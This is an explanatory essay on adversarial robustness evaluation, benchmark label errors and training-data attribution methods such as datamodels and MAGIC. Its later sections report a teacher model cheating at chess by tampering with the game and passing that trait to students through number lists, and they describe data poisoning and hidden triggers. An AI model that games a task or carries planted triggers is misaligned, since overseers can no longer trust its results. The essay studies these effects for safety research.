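*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty applies when a network's logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, differ between an image and its attacked version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, compared with 3.9% for the paper's version of adversarial training without the penalty.

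In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the models released by the defence's inventors and measured 0.6% accuracy. The network gave the attackers' chosen label 98.6% of the time. They used a standard attack but ran it for up to 1,000 steps, while the original tests used at most ten. The defence had sometimes made the loss bumpier around each image, which slowed the search for a damaging change but did not stop it from succeeding.

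The two figures may come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published numbers came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% is therefore decisive evidence against the released models, but outsiders could not test the 27.9%.

### Do newer benchmarks have the same problems?

Similar problems affect current benchmarks, including those for language models. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which Mądry co-wrote but Engstrom did not, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues took samples from 15 older benchmarks and checked by hand every question that at least one of several models got wrong. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 26 were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise unusable. About half of the models' errors on those 300 questions came from faults in the benchmark.

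The other half were real. People often assumed that a model scoring 95% on such a test had mastered it and missed only the bad questions. This assumption hid failures on simple tasks. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these failures may be gone, but a noisy benchmark can hide new failures in the same way.

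Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks, using 114 models, for questions that stronger models are less likely to get "right", which suggests that the official answer is wrong. Other language models judged the official answer wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. Some of the errors came unchanged from older benchmarks. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Like the ImageNet models that predicted labels people rejected, it had probably picked up quirks of the benchmark, either from leaked test data or from tuning.

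Estimates of label errors depend on the judge, though. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of a test of which replies people prefer. One language model confirmed 191 errors among 450 suspicious pairs, but the three models used as judges unanimously confirmed only 38.

Models also still rely on irrelevant clues. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) covers a benchmark of scanned documents, many with printed identification codes. Removing the codes made every model trained on the benchmark less accurate, while four general-purpose models not trained on it became slightly more accurate.

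Replacing a flawed benchmark may only help for a while. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, because test material had increasingly leaked into training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too.

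Safety tests have similar faults. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports an audit of 24 benchmarks that test for alignment failures. Eight had defects that change whether an answer counts as a failure. One of these benchmarks is part of a test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. It counts any incorrect answer as sycophantic, so a model that doesn't know the answer gets the same mark as one that is flattering the user.

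## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

A benchmark score measures how a model behaves but does not explain why. Part of the explanation lies in the training data. Data attribution predicts how an output would have changed if the model had trained without certain examples. Researchers can check the prediction by removing those examples, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. This is a stricter test than asking people whether the examples look relevant.

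The best of these predictions are now very accurate for small models, but there is little evidence either way for large language models that go through several stages of training.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, a paper to which Engstrom was an equal lead contributor, took the most direct route. They trained a huge number of networks on random subsets of the data, then looked for a simple rule that connects the subset to the output. For one fixed test image, the rule is a linear function:

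margin ≈ θ₀ + θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is 1 if training example i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The correct-class margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction.

Suppose there are three training examples, the intercept θ₀ is −1, and the weights are +2, +1 and −0.5. Training on all three gives a margin of −1 + 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the prediction is correct. Removing only the first example lowers the margin to −0.5, and the prediction becomes wrong. Removing only the third raises the margin to 2, because that example was pushing the network towards a wrong label.

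CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each datamodel has 50,000 weights. The team trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the images, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. They then fitted the weights with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, since most training images should have little effect on any one prediction. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks per half.

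New random halves are a fairly easy test, because the datamodels were fitted to subsets of the same kind. The datamodels also worked on a harder test, in which the team removed specific groups of 10 to 1,280 images. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

The team also used the weights to search for the smallest group of training images whose removal would flip a prediction. For about half of the 300 test images they tried, removing roughly 200 to 250 training images, around half a percent of the data, was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the flip in over 90% of cases. Training images with large weights also tended to closely resemble the test image. This exposed near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets, another flaw that can inflate a benchmark score.

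Datamodels take a lot of computation to build. Each network took only 17 seconds to train, but training 300,000 of them takes about two months on a single high-end processor, and the whole project used about four million. A datamodel is also linear, so it gives each training example a fixed effect, whatever else is in the training set. If a prediction depends on having at least one of two identical images in the training set, removing either has no effect but removing both has a large one. No pair of fixed weights can express that. A datamodel predicts what a training procedure produces on average, so it can't fully explain the behaviour of one particular network.

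### Differentiating through training

Calculus can replace most of the retraining. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* treats training as a single function. Its inputs are choices made before or during training, such as how much weight each example gets, and its output is a number, such as the trained model's loss on a test question. Each training step is differentiable, so the whole function has a derivative, called the metagradient. If the derivative for an example is −0.03, giving that example slightly more weight lowers the test loss at a rate of 0.03 per unit of weight.

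The chain rule works backwards from the last training step and needs the model's state at every step. Storing all those states takes far too much memory, so the team's algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few and recomputes the rest. For example, it could save the state every 32 steps in a run of 1,024 steps. To work backwards, it would restart from the last saved state, recompute the 32 steps that follow, differentiate through them, delete the recomputed states and move to the previous saved state. The computer would then hold at most about 64 states at once, but it would run the training steps twice. REPLAY can nest this procedure so that memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training must be exactly repeatable, including the order of the data.

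Even a correct derivative may be useless, because with standard training procedures the team often got infinite values, or derivatives that changed wildly after a tiny change to the data. So they looked for "metasmooth" procedures, in which nearby training setups have similar derivatives. To test a procedure, they trained the model three times with slightly different data and checked whether its parameters kept moving in the same direction. Wider networks, a different placement of the normalisation layers and a scaled-down final layer all helped, but usually made the model slightly less accurate.

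### Predicting a single training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used metagradients for attribution. Their method fixes every source of randomness, including the network's starting point and the order of the data, and asks how this specific model would have turned out with different data. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the test loss with respect to the weight of example i. The predicted change in loss from removing a set R is then

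change ≈ −Σ gᵢ, summed over the examples i in R

One metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible removal, but only for one test item.

To score the predictions, they removed random sets of examples, retrained without each set and measured the real losses. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and real losses, averaged over test items. A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. The table gives scores for removals of about 1% of the data. The earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, approximate the derivative instead of computing it exactly.

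| Model | Training data | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Wikipedia text | close to 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, 2 billion parameters | about 270,000 instructions with answers | 0.97 | about 0 |

MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects closely, which a high ranking score does not guarantee. The earlier methods' predictions were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, repeats the GPT-2 experiment with 400 retrained models and reports comparable scores.

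Gemma-2B appears to be the largest model for which anyone has compared the predicted effects of removing training data with the results of actual retraining. That test covered only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, and used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original two billion parameters unchanged. The 0.97 therefore applies only to the instruction data's effect on that add-on, and provides no evidence about which web pages in Gemma's original training mattered.

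### Choosing data, and corrupting it

If researchers can predict how examples affect a model, they can choose better training data. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, tried this on about 217 million chunks of web text. They used four small language models to estimate how each chunk would affect performance on three tasks, kept the chunks predicted to help most, and trained larger models on them. On average across 15 benchmarks, a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one trained on randomly chosen text with twice the computing power.

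They also tested two standard filters, which select text that resembles supposedly high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books. These did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. Some of the text DsDm selected looked poor to a person. Its selections for a reading-comprehension task included a rambling advertisement for sofas, and those for other tasks often included apparent nonsense. As with the networks that learned from images that looked mislabelled, human judgement was a bad guide to which data a model could learn from. The web text had already had basic cleaning, though, so the result does not support training on spam.

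Models generally improved most on benchmarks that resembled the three target tasks. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of how well a model completes everyday descriptions, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the same method could help with "aligning" models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, if the target tasks measured alignment. They did not try this, and any flaw in the measurement would affect which data the method selects. For example, if a test counted mistakes made from ignorance as flattery, the method would select data for the wrong thing.

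Metagradients allow a more direct search, which repeatedly adjusts the dataset to lower the loss on a target set. In a public contest for choosing image and caption data, the metagradient team scored 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the previous leader and 0.13 for no filtering. Choosing Gemma-2B's instruction data this way improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points over training on all of it. The search also showed signs of overfitting on the instruction data, since it tuned about 270,000 counts against a handful of test questions.

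The same search can make a model worse. By altering a small fraction of the training images, the team lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point. Much of the damage remained when they trained a network with a standard procedure that the attack had not been designed for. The model was a small image classifier and the attack aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on language models. But it does show that earlier attempts to damage models with a little bad data had little effect partly because the attacks were weak, just as some defences against adversarial examples looked strong only because nobody had tested them hard enough.

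### Where the predictions break down

A MAGIC prediction for one test item takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is manageable for a single puzzling output, but doing it for thousands would be very demanding. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute needed by differentiating weighted combinations of many test losses, then estimating the result for each test item from these. They have tested this on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters.

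Accuracy also falls as more data is removed, because the method uses a linear approximation around the full training set. Ilyas and Engstrom's scores were clearly lower when they removed 20% of the data. They removed examples at random, whereas someone investigating a model would more often ask about a related group, such as everything from one website. Such a group may have a much larger effect than a random set of the same size, which would make the approximation less accurate.

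Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative independent test, in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, then tested them on 200 problems that needed a new combination of familiar operations. When they applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers in the calculation grew until about 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth fixed the overflow, but the predictions scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 12 retrained models for each run.

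MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, it scored at least 0.86 in each of four windows of 100 steps. In the smaller model, it scored −0.08 over a window of 400 steps, although the batch size had changed too. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the length of training, along with the learning rate, as a main source of error in related methods. A smoother training procedure might help MAGIC work over longer stretches, but the stronger damping that Lee and colleagues tried stopped the 86-million-parameter model from learning the arithmetic at all.

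Fixed randomness was also a serious limitation. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the rankings were at most 0.09. A list of the most influential documents in one run may therefore be almost useless for predicting which will matter most in the next. Broader patterns did carry over, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. For questions about a training procedure rather than one model, Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging over several seeds, which multiplies the computation needed.

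Behaviour is also harder to trace when a model is trained in stages. Lee and colleagues gave two models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The one first trained on computer code then solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one first trained on web text solved 26. MAGIC was almost perfectly accurate within the arithmetic stage for both models. But its scores for the arithmetic data can't explain the difference between the models, which came from the earlier stage. Commercial language models usually go through pretraining and several later stages, so an accurate account of the last stage could miss the main cause of a behaviour.

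### Which data mattered, and what the model learned

Even a perfect prediction identifies only which examples mattered, not what the model learned from them. Lee and colleagues also continued training the larger model without any worked examples, and it solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples were essential, but they used the same layout as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn the arithmetic, the layout or both.

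Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that different claims about how training data affects a model need separate evidence. Attribution can show that certain documents contributed to a behaviour. Reading them may suggest why, but a convincing explanation could still be wrong. If changing the data improves the model, that shows the change worked but doesn't prove the explanation. To learn how the data shaped the model's internal computation, researchers have to study the model itself.

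Their main example is a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. The team first ranked whole documents by their estimated influence. Removing the top 10% and retraining cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half the documents cut it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up harmful passages with common words and odd isolated tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When the team instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, in models of up to one billion parameters. This is encouraging for alignment because the intervention worked in newly trained models. The study also shows that an attribution method can roughly identify the right data and still lead to a poor fix.

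Studies of larger models often use an easier test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) covers models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers planted a small set of bad examples in clean training data, such as ones that cause harmful answers or a hidden trigger, and checked whether their method ranked those examples highest. This tests whether a method can find a known cause, but not whether its predicted effects match the results of retraining. A natural fault may also have thousands of weak causes instead of a small planted set.

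*Small edits, large models* (2026) uses MAGIC to study how advocacy on Wikipedia affects the values that language models express. The researchers repeated the analysis over ten training runs because the scores depended on the order of the documents. In each run, they also retrained without five subsets of the data, and the predicted rankings matched the real ones perfectly. This is a good example for such studies to follow, though it too concerns fine-tuning.

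### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to find problems by reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student's training data contains neither the instruction nor the word "cat", yet when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before.

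Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in 13% when the prompt was empty, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

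Later evidence suggests that "artifact" is too strong a word. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when training all the parameters of a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same for teachers whose internal activations the researchers had altered. Tang and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting points and training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students named the animal more readily than every control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When both the starting point and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, and their median gain was under one point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes transfer as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the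 same model, but possible between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a trait closer to a real alignment failure than a taste for cats. Their teacher model cheated in a chess task that it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences, and on the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of non-cheating teachers. In another experiment, a student trained on data with no names and no French partly learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the results are sensitive to the setup and that students showed the behaviours less strongly than their teachers.

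Attribution has an advantage here because it measures an example's effect regardless of what the example looks like. But it may not help much if each example contributes only a little. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. In one family of small models, the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect, and in another 5% to 36%. Where frequencies carry the trait, no particular list is responsible, and removing a small group of lists would change very little. A more useful counterfactual is to replace the whole dataset with one from an unbiased copy of the teacher, as these studies do for their control students, but that requires knowing which model produced the data.
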